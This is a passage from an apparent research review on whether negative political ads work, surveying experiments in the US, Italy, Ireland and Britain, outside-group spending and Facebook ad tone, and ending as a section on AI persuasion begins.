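*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* reports an experiment that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck repeated in each of 29 weeks between March and Election Day of the 2016 presidential race. Each time, they randomly assigned a representative sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans to watch one or two current campaign ads or a car insurance commercial. In all, they made 59 experimental comparisons covering 49 ads and 34,000 people.

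The ads moved the rating of the candidate they praised or attacked by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They moved the vote by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Ads from outside groups worked no better than those from candidates, and independents were no easier to persuade than partisans.

Coppock and colleagues concluded that attack ads and promotional ads worked about equally well, but their results don't rule out a substantial advantage for attack ads in winning votes. Attack ads did better on the vote by 2.8 percentage points, four times the average effect of an ad. The 95% margin of error was about 3.1 points, so there may also be no difference. Attack ads did worse on ratings by a trivial 0.017 points.

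The comparison also measured only how ads changed ratings of the candidate they were about. If an attack on Trump made people dislike Clinton, the estimate would miss that part of the backlash. About three-quarters of the attacks tested were against Trump, so the results may reflect something particular to him as much as the general effect of attack ads.

The trial also shows how publication bias could have distorted the older literature. If Coppock and colleagues had published only their statistically significant results on ratings, readers would have seen four experiments, one with a large effect in the intended direction and three in which the ads backfired. Theorists might have tried to explain the difference, even though chance was enough to produce it.

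Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analyzed 146 experiments on 617 ads by 51 Democratic or left-leaning campaigns. The data came from Swayable, a company that tests ads for campaigns. More than 500,000 participants saw either a campaign ad or a public service announcement on a subject such as smoking, then rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate. The researchers received every test of a candidate ad, whether or not the ad had worked, so publication bias is not a concern.

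Research assistants coded each ad's tone. The table gives the results for vote choice in percentage points. The tone comparisons come from the study's *Online Appendix*, and the corrected 2018 spread comes from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. The spread is the standard deviation of the ads' true effects, excluding variation due to chance.

| Elections | Average effect of an ad | Spread between ads | Positive ads compared with negative | Contrast ads compared with negative |
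|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, Congress and state offices | 2.3 | 1.4 | +0.6 | −1.4 |
| 2020, Congress and state offices | 1.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| 2020, president | 0.8 | 0.3 | +0.7 | +0.3 |

Positive ads did better than negative ones in 2018, worse in the 2020 congressional and state races, and better in the 2020 presidential race. Only the presidential gap was statistically significant, but it was nearly as large as the average effect of an ad. It was also in the opposite direction from the 2016 estimate. Perhaps most voters had made up their minds about Trump by 2020, so attacks on him were less persuasive, while ads introducing Biden still helped him. Neither study tested this explanation.

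Tone did not predict success consistently. Hewitt and colleagues also looked at many other features, including anger, testimonials, name-calling and the sex of the speaker, and almost none of those did either. The 2018 results gave campaigns a reason to avoid contrast ads, but the 2020 results did not. More recently, Grow Progress' *Contrast, Don’t Just Criticize* reports that contrast messages did best among six that the company tested on voters ahead of the 2026 congressional elections. Grow Progress sells message testing to campaigns, and six messages are too few to support a general rule.

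Hewitt and colleagues' comparison is limited because the campaigns chose the tone of each ad, so positive and negative ads may also have differed in subject or quality. It also included only ads that supported Democrats. People who have agreed to watch an ad for a survey pay far more attention than people at home, and the researchers estimated that the effects measured in surveys are roughly a hundred times as large as those in the field.

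### How quickly the effect fades

An ad's effect also has to last until people vote. In the best-known test of this, Alan Gerber and three other political scientists randomly varied how much television advertising different parts of Texas received in 2006 and interviewed voters during the campaign. At the highest volume, the ads shifted opinion by about 5 percentage points. According to J-PAL, a research center that promotes randomized trials, the effect was gone within a week of the ads ending.

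J-PAL's calculation shows how misleading an early measurement can be. A 5-point shift among 14 million Texans is 700,000 people, and advertising at that volume cost about $3 million a week, or less than $5 for each person persuaded. That would be very cheap if the election were held that week, but Hewitt and colleagues use an estimate of $200 per vote, which other researchers derived from election results. One reason for the gap is probably that the ads' effects fade quickly.

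Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) measured the effect of digital ads on actual votes. They randomly chose which precincts received the ads, which were viewed more than 1.1 million times in all, then checked the official results. The effect on the Democratic share of the vote was small.

It is unclear whether the effects of attack ads last longer than those of positive ads. People remember attacks better, which might make the effects last, but someone can remember an ad and no longer care about it. The Texas experiment was too small to compare different ads, and Hewitt and colleagues found little research on whether some ads' effects outlast others'. This is a serious gap because most trials ask people how they would vote within minutes of seeing the ad. An attack ad that does no better than a positive one at first could be much more or much less effective than it a month later.

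If effects fade within days, the ads still running when people vote matter most. Software that cuts production from weeks to minutes would then be especially useful for late attacks, which leave the opponent little time to answer.

### Why consultants keep recommending attacks

Many people in politics find the research hard to believe because they think someone would have noticed if attacks did not work. Lau and colleagues quote a reporter who summarized the professional view by saying that consultants are "paid way too much to be mistaken about whether poison is effective".

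Consultants may not be well placed to notice. As The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work* points out, a campaign can't run a second version of itself as a control group. Consultants can see the polls, and a former New Mexico state senator quoted by Lau and colleagues said that an opponent's ratings visibly fall while a negative ad is running. That may well be true, and it fits the evidence that attacks hurt their targets. But a drop in the opponent's ratings doesn't show how far the attacker's own support has fallen, or how much of the damage will remain on Election Day.

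The usual methods of choosing ads don't help much either. Lempinen (2024), in *Deep data—and big money—are driving a new era in political advertising*, describes the standard practice as showing an ad to a focus group of 10 or 15 people and relying on instinct. An ad that shifts one voter in a hundred will usually shift nobody in a group of 15.

People are then more likely to remember attacks that succeeded than attacks that failed. Geer found that George H. W. Bush had overtaken Michael Dukakis in the 1988 polls before the attacks began, yet political professionals often cite Bush's victory as proof that attacks work. In 2004, a group of consultants produced the Swift Boat ads against John Kerry, which many people credit with damaging his campaign. The next year, the same consultants made an ad in which the ex-wife of New Jersey's Democratic candidate for governor criticized him. The ad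 backfired, and the Democrat easily won what had been a close race.

These are good reasons to doubt consultants' confidence, but they don't show that consultants are wrong to buy attacks. The research finds that attacks are no better than praise on average, not that they are useless. If attacks suit some races and praise suits others, and campaigns are reasonably good at telling which, then the attack ads and promotional ads they make should perform about equally well, which is roughly what the trials found. This result therefore doesn't show that a campaign could switch from one to the other without losing anything.

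Small advantages can also be worth paying for. At $200 per vote, a $1 million advertising budget gains about 5,000 votes. If attacks were 10% more effective than praise in a particular race, choosing them would gain another 500. An extra 500 votes would decide very few elections, but no existing experiment could rule out an advantage that small, and a campaign in a close race might reasonably act on a hunch that it exists.

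As a further explanation, Lau and colleagues suggest that most candidates have one or two positive themes but can try many different attacks on different groups of voters. This bears directly on cheap AI production, and it matters more when campaigns can test their ads. Hewitt and colleagues assume that an ad costs $15,000 to make and that testing it costs $2.50 per viewer. In their simulation, a campaign with $5 million gains about 25,000 votes without testing, and about 15,000 more if it makes several ads, tests them and runs the best one.

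If AI removes most of the $15,000 cost, a campaign can afford to test far more ideas. Suppose it accurately tests ten different attack ads and two different promotional ads, all drawn from the same range of quality. The best of the twelve will be an attack 83% of the time (ten out of twelve), even though attacks are no better on average. This holds only if the ten attacks really differ, since ten versions of one accusation would probably perform much alike. But a campaign may well find that many against an opponent with a long public record.

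## Who gains when a candidate attacks: the Italian mayoral experiment

Most research on attack ads concerns American races between two candidates, where whatever hurts one usually helps the other. When a third serious candidate is running, voters who dislike both the attack and its target can vote for that candidate instead. Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari (2023), in *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning*, tested this during a mayoral election in Italy and found that the candidate who was neither the attacker nor the target benefited most.

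### Canvassing in Cava de' Tirreni

Cava de' Tirreni is a town of about 55,000 people in southern Italy. In its 2015 election, a center-right coalition backed the incumbent mayor, Marco Galdi. His two main rivals were a center-left challenger and Armando Lamberti, who was supported by three local centrist lists. Lamberti agreed to let the researchers randomize part of his campaign.

They divided the town's 55 voting precincts at random into three groups. Lamberti's volunteers delivered a positive message in 18 precincts, attacked Galdi in another 18, and stayed out of the remaining 19. For three weeks before the vote, 20 volunteers knocked on doors, talked to residents and left flyers in mailboxes. The two flyers looked the same and had equally long slogans. The positive one promised more dialogue, more transparency and better local services with Lamberti, while the negative one blamed Galdi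 for five years of old politics, waste, high taxes and debt. Lamberti approved both texts but did not know which precincts got which message. No other candidate canvassed door to door.

The attack was mild. In a survey after the election, 35% of voters in the negative precincts thought Lamberti had campaigned negatively, compared with 23% in the positive ones.

The center-left challenger, who had no part in the exchange, did 3.7 percentage points better in the precincts where Lamberti attacked than in those where he promoted himself, a large gain for a candidate who averaged 29.4% across the canvassed precincts. The challenger also did more than 3 points better where Lamberti attacked than in the precincts without canvassing, so the attack itself seems to have caused the gain. Lamberti's share was 0.8 points lower where he attacked and Galdi's was 0.4 points lower, but both differences were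 well within the margin of error, and turnout barely differed.

The attacker and target lost only 1.2 points between them, so the other 2.5 points of the third candidate's gain would have to come from minor candidates, who took almost a third of the vote and whom the flyers did not mention. It is hard to see why an attack on Galdi would take votes from them, so chance probably affected the exact numbers. With only 36 canvassed precincts, even a 2-point loss for Lamberti would not have been statistically significant. The evidence for the third candidate's gain is stronger. It ranged from 2.7 to 4.5 points depending on the analysis, and when the researchers reshuffled the precincts 1,000 times, a gain as large as the real one came up only about 3% of the time.

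The reason for the gain is less clear. Lamberti finished a distant third and missed the runoff. Voters he talked out of supporting Galdi may have thought less of both men, or they may have picked the challenger with a better chance of winning.

### An election with invented candidates

Galasso and his coauthors ran a survey experiment with 2,971 Italians to rule out tactical voting. They asked people to imagine having just moved to Castelgufo, an invented town about to elect a mayor. Actors played the candidates, all married men in their forties with children and no party ideology. In the three-candidate version, respondents read that all three had similar chances of winning.

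Every respondent saw a positive video from the incumbent and one of three videos from the challenger, assigned at random. In the first, the challenger set out proposals for tourism and the local economy. In the second, he calmly criticized the incumbent's record on the same issues, and in the third he made the same criticism while shouting and pounding the table. Some respondents chose between these two candidates, and others also saw a positive video from a third. The table shows how they voted.

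| | Challenger is positive | Challenger attacks calmly | Challenger attacks aggressively |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two candidates** | | | |
| Challenger | 54% | 46% | 32.5% |
| Incumbent | 46% | 54% | 67.5% |
| **Three candidates** | | | |
| Challenger | 29.4% | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Incumbent | 34.7% | 30.0% | 30.7% |
| Third candidate | 35.9% | 53.0% | 54.4% |

In the three-way race, the calm attack lowered the attacker's support by 12 points and raised the third candidate's by 17. The incumbent's drop of almost 5 points was not statistically significant. In the two-way race, people who disliked the attack could only choose its target, who gained 8 points. Respondents could not abstain, so the survey can't show how many of the people who disliked the attack would have stayed home.

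People thought less of the candidate when he attacked. In the three-way race, 34% of those who saw his positive video expected him to make a good mayor, compared with 19% of those who saw the calm attack. The share who considered him ideologically extreme rose from 9% to about 20%, and fewer people expected him to cooperate with neighboring towns.

Voters may have marked the attacking challenger down partly because his video offered no proposals while his rivals' videos did, and not only as backlash against the attack. A campaign that runs an attack ad instead of a promotional one also gives up the chance to present proposals, so the comparison fits the choice campaigns face. But it probably exaggerates how much voters punish criticism itself. Experiments with invented candidates also tend to produce larger effects, which helps explain why the third candidate's gain was more than four times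 as large as in Cava de' Tirreni.

### Why a third candidate changes the calculation

Galasso and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. Each voter has a favorite and leaves only if the favorite's reputation falls far enough behind a rival's. Suppose an attack lowers the target's reputation by 3 points on some scale and the attacker's by 2. In a two-way race, the attacker gains 1 point relative to the target, so the target's least committed supporters switch to the attacker. If there is a third candidate with an undamaged reputation, the voters who leave the target go to that candidate instead, and so do some of the attacker's own supporters, so the attacker loses votes and gains none.

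The model leaves out ideology, and including it would soften this conclusion. A left-wing voter who gives up on one left-wing party may well prefer another left-wing party that has behaved badly to a right-wing party that has behaved well. Even so, the Italian experiments suggest that an attacker may do considerably worse than the equal split of gains that Nakaguma and Souza assumed.

*Going negative when spoiled for choice?* (Duggan, Crepaz and Kneafsey, 2024) found a similar pattern in Ireland, where voters rank candidates from many parties. Supporters of Sinn Féin and Fine Gael watched a real party video in which one of these parties attacked the other. Afterwards, 28 of the target's 534 supporters (5.2%) and 21 of the attacker's 614 supporters (3.4%) gave their first preference to someone else. Of these 49 people, only six moved from the target to the attacker, while 41 chose a party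 or independent candidate not involved in the attack. The percentages probably overstate the attack's effect, because some people change their answer whenever a survey asks the same question twice. The study had a control group of 271 people that could have measured this, but the analysis did not include it. Where the switchers went is more informative, although there were only 49 of them.

If candidates understand these incentives, they should attack less in crowded races. Nearly all American general elections have only two serious candidates, so *Negative Advertising and Political Competition* (Gandhi, Iorio and Urban, 2016) tests this in primaries, where candidates compete for their party's nomination. It matches records of television ads to primaries for governor, the Senate and the House between 2000 and 2008, and counts candidates as viable if they won at least 10% of the vote.

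| Viable candidates | Ads with any criticism of an opponent | Ads that only attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 17% |
| 3 | 18% | 8% |
| 4 | 17% | 8% |
| 5 or more | 12% | 0% |

Most of the decline occurs between two-candidate and three-candidate races. The last row covers fewer than 6,000 of about 575,000 airings, so it is weak evidence about very crowded races. The gap between two-candidate races and larger ones remained after the researchers controlled for the office, the party, whether an incumbent was running and the time left before the election. The gap was larger in close races.

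Candidates in a crowded primary might hold back because of spillover, but they might also want to avoid making many enemies in their own party. If that second reason were the whole explanation, restraint should end once someone attacks. But in two-candidate races the opponent answered the first attack 51% of the time, while in three-candidate races either of the two opponents did so only 21% of the time.

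More seriously, attacks can affect who counts as viable. If they push one of three candidates below 10%, a negative three-candidate race is counted as a two-candidate race. Gandhi and colleagues avoided this problem by also counting everyone on the ballot, and still found that ads in two-candidate races were about 15 percentage points more likely to contain criticism. When they counted only candidates who finished within 10 points of the winner, the gap in ads with any criticism was 18 points, but the gap in pure attack ads fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that a third candidate discourages criticism in general is therefore stronger than the evidence that one discourages pure attack ads.

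### What makes voters punish an attacker

Backlash also depends on what the attack is about. *Personal attacks or policy debates?* (Duggan, Milazzo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with British election leaflets. In June 2022 the polling company YouGov showed 1,664 people a neutral leaflet from an invented member of parliament and one from a challenger. One candidate was always Labour and the other Conservative. Every version of the challenger's leaflet included the same positive material about the challenger. Some versions also attacked the opponent's position on local issues, some the opponent's background, and some both. The personal attacks followed a common theme in real British leaflets, that the opponent is an out-of-touch elite who went to Oxford or has spent their whole career in politics.

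On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated the leaflet with the personal attack 1.7 points more negative than the purely positive one. The personal attack made them like the challenger less, and they liked the target no less and possibly more. Policy attacks did not measurably change opinions of either candidate, although with about 400 people per version the experiment could have missed small effects. Because the challenger's positive material was the same in every version, the drop in the challenger's ratings can't be due to a lack of proposals, as it might be in the Italian survey. Combining praise and attack in the same message, as contrast ads do, therefore doesn't necessarily protect the sponsor.

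In April 2025 the researchers asked another 300 people about individual statements from the leaflets. Respondents preferred the challenger's background to the target's, so the attacks were aimed at real weaknesses. But when a candidate brought up an opponent's background, respondents were more likely to call the campaign uncivil and the information irrelevant to their vote. So a true, unflattering fact can backfire if voters don't think it's relevant to the job. This fits earlier American research. Kim Fridkin and Patrick Kenney found in 2011 that many voters consider candidates' personal traits irrelevant, and other studies found more backlash against attacks on an opponent's family or religion.

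Standards of civility vary by country. In the American experiment by Brooks and Geer, attacks on character worked differently from attacks on policy only when the language was uncivil, and one of their examples was about a candidate's failed marriages. British leaflets almost never go that far, yet British voters punished much milder personal remarks. In Castelgufo, the attacker lost another 13.5 points in the two-way race when the delivery was aggressive, but only 2 in the three-way race, which was not statistically significant. Perhaps, in the three-way race, the calm version was enough to send most of the people whom an attack could put off to the third candidate.

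The same attack may also hurt some candidates more than others. Herrnson, Lay and Stokes suggested in 2003 that women face more backlash for going negative, and Nai and others later found this especially in countries where few women hold office. Voters also seem more forgiving of a candidate who replies to an attack than of one who attacks first. A candidate can avoid some blame by leaving the attack to an outside group.

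Party loyalty protects attackers among their own supporters. In the British experiment, people who identified with the attacker's party or the target's hardly changed their opinion of the attacker. Almost all the damage was among people with no party and supporters of other parties, whose votes a challenger most needs. In Ireland, some of the attackers' own voters switched, but they had been less certain of their choice beforehand, averaging 6.2 out of 10 compared with 8.4 for everyone else.

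Backlash may also grow as an election approaches. For *Unintended Consequences of Negative Campaigning*, Walter and van der Eijk (2019) followed 19,123 English voters through the 2015 general election. After controlling for earlier preferences and party loyalty, they found that people liked a party up to 0.86 points less on a scale from 0 to 10 if they thought it mainly criticized others. The estimated effect was about 40% stronger at the end of the 38-day campaign than at the beginning. Voters also came to like their second-choice party more if it seemed more positive than their first choice. These shifts are small, but 14% of voters rated their top two parties within a point of each other. The study relies on voters' own impressions of the campaigns, so some may have thought a party negative because they already liked it less. If the pattern is real, last-minute attacks are riskier, even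 if AI makes them easier to produce.

### Cheap attacks with two parties or many

When an attack sends votes to a third candidate, making ads more cheaply does not bring those votes back. In the earlier example, a promotional ad won 1,000 votes, and an attack took 1,500 from the target but lost 300 to backlash. With only two candidates, the attack gains 1,200 votes and is the better choice if the ads cost the same. If a third candidate picks up 600 of the target's lost votes, the attack gains only 600, so the promotional ad is better even if AI makes both almost free.

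A candidate who posts a fabricated video anonymously could avoid backlash, but not spillover to the third candidate. In the model by Galasso and colleagues, when an attack damages only its target, the voters who leave the target are indifferent between the two remaining candidates, so the attacker still has to share the gain.

Cheap attacks should therefore push campaigns toward negativity more strongly in two-party systems like that of the United States than in multi-party ones, where parties may also need each other to form a government. Comparisons between countries give this prediction only mixed support. Gandhi and colleagues cite research showing that New Zealand's campaigns became more positive after the country adopted proportional representation in 1996 and moved from two main parties to several. In *Attack politics from Albania to Zimbabwe*, Valli and Nai (2020) expected the same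 pattern worldwide and tested for it with expert ratings of 404 candidates in 84 national elections. But according to Duggan, Crepaz and Kneafsey, Valli and Nai found no difference between candidates in multi-party systems and other candidates in how often they go negative. Another international comparison, *Going negative worldwide*, concluded that a country's political context matters mostly indirectly, by changing how candidates' own characteristics affect their tone.

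The number of parties on the ballot may be a poor measure of how much choice voters have. English voters could generally choose among five parties in 2015, but only the Conservatives and Labour had a realistic hope of leading the government, and voters rated those two parties' campaigns the most negative. If a multi-party election comes down to two contenders, they could have much the same reason to attack as candidates in an American race, unless voters who tire of both see a third option worth voting for.

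## Two earlier drops in the cost of attacking: outside groups and Facebook ads

Two changes since 2010 have made it easier to attack an opponent in US elections. First, outside groups gained the right to spend unlimited sums on ads that no candidate has to take responsibility for, so candidates face less backlash for attacks. Then Facebook made ads cheaper to deliver by letting campaigns show them to a chosen list of people for a few dollars. Outside groups mostly ran attack ads, but candidates were less negative on Facebook than on television.

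### Who has to own an ad

The Stand By Your Ad rule, part of a 2002 federal law, requires candidates for federal office who advertise on television or radio to say in their own voice that they approve the message. On television, they must also appear on screen or in a photograph. One aim was to make campaigns less negative, on the theory that candidates would not want voters to see and hear them endorsing a nasty ad.

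This probably did not work. In a dissertation experiment, Kim (2009) tested positive and negative candidate ads with the statement at the beginning, at the end or left out. Only the ad's tone had a significant effect on its own on what people thought of the ad and whether they intended to vote for its sponsor. The statement mattered only in combination with other factors. Even under the rule, two-thirds of the ad airings that candidates paid for in 2024 criticized an opponent.

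Outside groups have to identify themselves too, but their notice has them take responsibility for the ad's content and state that no candidate authorized it. Under the regulation quoted in *The Origin of 501(c)(4) Political Advertisements* (2011), such an ad is an independent expenditure if it calls for a candidate's election or defeat and the sponsor did not make it "in cooperation, consultation, or concert with" a candidate or party.

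Groups could run hostile ads before 2010, as the Swift Boat campaign against John Kerry showed, but that year such ads became easier to fund. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court ruled that corporations and unions could spend unlimited amounts on independent ads, and later rulings extended this right to other kinds of group. One result was the super PAC, which can accept unlimited donations as long as it doesn't coordinate its ads with a candidate.

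Attacking through a group often costs more. Federal law entitles candidates, but not groups, to a television station's lowest rates in the last 60 days before a general election. In the earlier example, a $220,000 attack ad loses the target 1,500 votes and the attacker 300. In a two-candidate race, that is a net gain of 1,200 votes for the attacker, or 5.5 for every $1,000. If a group pays 50% more for the airtime, the same ad costs $310,000. Even with no backlash, the gain is 1,500 votes, or 4.8 for every $1,000. The group's ad wins fewer votes per dollar but more each time it airs, and donors can give a super PAC far more than a candidate may accept.

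### Whether voters blame the candidate

That calculation depends on voters not blaming the candidate for a group's attack. Several experiments have tested this by showing people the same ad with different sponsors.

Brooks (2012), in *Faculty Forum*, describes a study that Brooks and Michael Murov ran on a large national sample of American adults. An attack was equally persuasive whether it came from a candidate or an independent group, but people penalized the candidate for sponsoring it.

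In a 2012 experiment by Weber, Dunaway and Johnson, students and other adults heard an ad about two invented candidates. The information was the same for everyone, but the notice at the end named the sponsor as a candidate, the National Rifle Association or a group nobody knew. The ad was most persuasive when it came from the unknown group, apparently because people found that group more credible than a candidate, who has an obvious motive, or the NRA, which many people already dislike.

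The same experiment included an amateurish version of the ad that differed in the music, the narrator's tone and some of the images. Production quality had no consistent effect. The sample was not representative (two-thirds of the participants were women), but if the result holds more widely, groups could make effective attack ads cheaply long before AI.

*Attacks without consequence?* (2015), by Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky, is the most direct test of whether outside groups shield candidates from backlash. In three experiments, participants saw the same negative ad from a candidate, a party or an outside group. Candidates benefited when a party ran the attack for them and benefited more when a group did, probably because many voters did not connect the candidate with an ad that someone else sponsored.

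### What happens when voters learn who paid

If groups benefit from being unknown, telling voters about their donors should make their attacks less effective. In an earlier experiment, *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Dowling and Wichowsky showed people an unknown group's attack ad and varied what they learned about its funding. People supported the attacked candidate more after seeing who the donors were. According to Raw Story's *Disclosing donors hurts political attack ads but keeping them secret hurts worse* (2013), a news article saying that the group kept its donors secret weakened the ad even more than naming the top donors did.

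That finding suggested a simple remedy: require groups that hide their donors to admit it in the ad. Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016), in *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, tested this on 2,020 people recruited online. Participants read about an invented state senate race, rated both candidates, watched a professionally made attack on the incumbent, Mike Erickson, and rated the candidates again. The ad accused Erickson of supporting tax credits for companies that moved jobs overseas and of voting to raise his own pay. Some people saw no notice about the sponsor. The others saw one of several notices, including these:

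- The challenger had paid for and approved the ad.
- A group called USA Forward had paid for it.
- USA Forward had paid for it and did not disclose its donors.
- USA Forward had paid for it, and its top donors included two individuals and two companies that had given between $1.1 million and $3 million each.

Every version of the ad hurt Erickson. His rating fell by more than one point on a five-point scale, and only 16% of participants said they would vote for him. His rating fell least when the challenger sponsored the ad, and significantly less than when the ad had no notice. Neither the ordinary group notice nor the admission that the donors were secret made a difference compared with no notice. Dowling and colleagues suspect that one extra clause at the end of an ad is too subtle for most viewers, whereas the 2013 participants had read a whole news article about the secrecy.

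Naming the donors looked more promising. Erickson's support was about as high when the ad listed the group's donors as when it carried the challenger's name. But it was significantly higher only than in the version that admitted secrecy. The difference from the ordinary group notice, which matters most for a law requiring donor lists, was not significant. Every version of the script also complained about Erickson's "special interests", which may have made viewers suspicious of money in politics whatever the notice said. A separate experiment by Ridout, Franz and Fowler supports the main conclusion more firmly. It found that donor disclosure made a group's attack only as effective as a candidate's, and that groups with small donors did no better than groups with large ones.

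None of these experiments measures how much backlash a candidate avoids in a real race when a group runs the attack. Voters know more about real candidates than about Mike Erickson, and an unknown group becomes better known after it has run the same ad for two months. Still, several experiments with different ads and participants found that an unfamiliar sponsor has an advantage.

### What outside groups did with the money

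Crossroads GPS, a conservative group that did not disclose its donors, was an early example. In 2010 it spent $16 million on ads that openly urged people to vote for or against a candidate, and more than $15 million of that paid for attacks on Democrats, according to the National Law Review. In *Negative, Angry, and Ubiquitous*, Fowler and Ridout (2012) recorded an unprecedented volume of television advertising that year. They attributed the increase partly to how easily outside groups could now raise and spend money, and described the ads as extremely negative.

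Outside groups were still much more negative than candidates in 2024. Pure attacks made up 71% of outside groups' ad airings, compared with 29% of candidates'. Party committees, which can also advertise independently of their candidates, run mostly attacks too.

In 2026, outside groups spent $3.69 billion on the Senate and House races, more than the $3.33 billion the candidates raised. Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) compiled these totals from reports to the Federal Election Commission. Of the outside money, 68% went to opposing candidates rather than supporting them, and the share was similar for Republicans (70%) and Democrats (65%). The share varied more among the five groups that spent the most.

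| Outside group | Spent on 2026 races | Share spent against a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| SLF PAC | $352.0 million | 96% |
| WinSenate | $282.6 million | 88% |
| No Going Back PAC | $273.4 million | 80% |
| HMP | $268.1 million | 98% |
| Texas PAC | $181.9 million | 62% |

These shares are not directly comparable with the 71% for television in 2024, because they measure dollars rather than airings and include mail and online ads. Groups also have to report spending as either for or against a candidate, so contrast ads have no separate category.

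Outside groups have reasons to attack besides escaping the backlash. A group that can't coordinate with a candidate will find it harder to make a warm biographical ad, which needs the candidate's time and family photographs, than an attack ad, which needs only the opponent's public record. Groups also concentrate on close races, where candidates attack more too. Some of their donors may care more about stopping one candidate than about electing the other.

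The growth of outside spending can also make a campaign look more negative than it is overall. If candidates and groups attacked at their 2024 rates and groups went from 10% to 40% of all airings, the share of attacks would rise from 33% to 46%. But candidates can stay positive when their allies attack for them. If they did, some of the groups' attacks would replace ones the candidates would otherwise have run, and the total would rise by less.

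Disclosure laws differ between states, so comparing states is another way to check whether accountability restrains attacks. Wood and Spencer (2012) found weak evidence that strict laws reduce the production of attack ads. That fits the experiments, but it's too weak to establish how much of the negativity since 2010 is due to groups avoiding blame.

### The same candidates on Facebook and television

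A television ad reaches everyone watching in a media market, including people in other districts or states who can't vote for the candidate. On Facebook, a campaign can buy a small number of views, limit them to a zip code or an age group, or upload a list of the people it wants to reach. Facebook ads can also be much cheaper to make, so they were a partial preview of what AI does to production costs.

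In a 2021 paper, Fowler and four other political scientists studied how candidates used Facebook ads in the 2018 elections. They collected ads from 7,298 candidates for Congress, state offices and state legislatures. Of these, 1,032 advertised on both Facebook and television, and 6,024 only on Facebook. Research assistants coded a sample of the Facebook ads, and the researchers trained software on this sample and on hand-coded television ads to estimate the tone of the rest. They defined tone only by which candidates an ad mentioned.

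The researchers compared each candidate's Facebook ads with the same candidate's television ads, because so many Facebook advertisers were running for minor offices that comparing all the ads would be misleading. The Facebook ads were clearly more positive, and both attack and contrast ads were more common on television. The gap was about the same size among ads that a candidate ran in the same week. Comparing ads from the same week matters because candidates generally start out positive and become more negative as Election Day approaches, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Campaigns’ Facebook Ad Use Depends on Timing, Goals*.

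Cheap delivery changed who could advertise. Fewer than 10% of candidates for state legislatures bought television ads, while about 40% bought Facebook ads. Ridout, one of the researchers, says in Washington State University's *Facebook political ads more partisan, less negative than TV* that social media can help challengers and lesser-known candidates. These candidates often have the strongest motive to attack. But the tone comparison is between the same candidate's ads on Facebook and on television, so it can't show whether the thousands of newcomers made the campaign as a whole more or less negative.

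### Why candidates attacked less on Facebook

The researchers had good reason to expect more attacks on Facebook. A television attack also reaches the target's supporters, who may resent it, but on Facebook a campaign could avoid most of this backlash by showing attacks only to its own side. Few candidates seemed to do this, so the researchers concluded that fear of backlash does not significantly constrain negative advertising.

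That conclusion seems too strong. A campaign gains little by showing attacks to people who already support it, even if they won't be offended. Campaigns mostly wanted these people to donate, share an email address, volunteer or vote, and a positive ad suits those purposes. Candidates may still worry about backlash from the undecided voters and opponents who see their television ads.

The content of the ads supports this explanation. Facebook ads were about 10 percentage points less likely to mention a policy issue, and they were more openly ideological. On a scale based on who donates to each candidate, the same candidate's ads were more extreme on Facebook. The difference was about a fifth of the distance between Pramila Jayapal, a leading House progressive, and Josh Gottheimer, a prominent Democratic moderate. So a campaign can become less negative and more partisan at the same time.

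Fundraising is probably not the full explanation. Donors can live anywhere, so a campaign that mainly wanted money would show many of its ads outside the state, but Facebook ads were less likely than television ads to reach people in other states. Some candidates appealed for money nationally, but most seem to have used the targeting to reach potential voters without paying to reach anyone else. Facebook's records give viewers' age, gender and state but not their politics, so the researchers had to infer that the audience was friendly from the ads' content and how campaigns build their lists. Facebook's software also affects who sees an ad, whatever audience the campaign chooses.

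The Stand By Your Ad rule, which requires candidates to say that they approve their ads, covers television and radio but not Facebook, where a written notice of who paid is enough. If having to speak the approval had been holding candidates back, they should have attacked more on Facebook. They attacked less, evidently because the friendlier audience there mattered more than the looser rule.

The gap between Facebook and television ads was still there in the 2024 presidential race, but it does not show that Facebook made campaigns more positive overall. Suppose a campaign that ran 50 promotional and 50 attack ads on television moves 20 of the promotional ones to Facebook. Its Facebook ads are now all positive and 62.5% of its television ads are attacks, but its overall mix hasn't changed. To tell whether cheap online delivery changed the overall mix, researchers would need to know what the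 same campaigns would have done without it.

### How well either case predicts the effect of AI

An ad's sponsor and audience can matter more to its tone than its price. Attacks multiplied when money moved to sponsors with little to lose from them. Ads were more positive when delivery became cheaper but the sponsor was still a named candidate talking mostly to supporters.

AI does not by itself change whose name is on an ad or who sees it. A candidate who uses it to write hundreds of versions of a Facebook ad for past donors will probably produce hundreds of partisan fundraising appeals. HMP, which spent 98% of its money against candidates, would probably use the same software to make more attacks. Cheaper production would lead each sponsor to make more of the ads it already makes, and the overall tone would depend on whose output grew more.

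The outside-group case is a closer guide to AI's effects if AI makes it easier to attack without taking responsibility. A super PAC has to register, report its spending and put its name on its ads. Someone who posts a fabricated video from an anonymous account may do none of these things, and a candidate who benefits from the video can deny any involvement. But the experiments on unknown sponsors used ordinary-looking ads from groups with respectable names. Their results may not apply to a video from an account that viewers have no reason to believe, especially if they suspect the video is fake.

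The Facebook case is a weaker guide to AI that can persuade strangers, because in 2018 targeting was most useful for reaching people a campaign already knew. If AI could write messages that reliably won over undecided voters, a campaign would have more reason to pay to reach them and might find attacks worth showing them. Fowler and the other researchers expected television advertising to become more like Facebook's as viewers moved to streaming services that allow similar targeting. That prediction assumes campaigns would keep using precise targeting mainly to rally their own supporters.

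## AI-written messages and chatbots: what the persuasion experiments found

AI might win over undecided voters by tailoring a message to each reader or by arguing with people one at a time. Experiments have found that tailoring helps little, but conversation helps a lot if people agree to talk.

### Messages tailored to the reader

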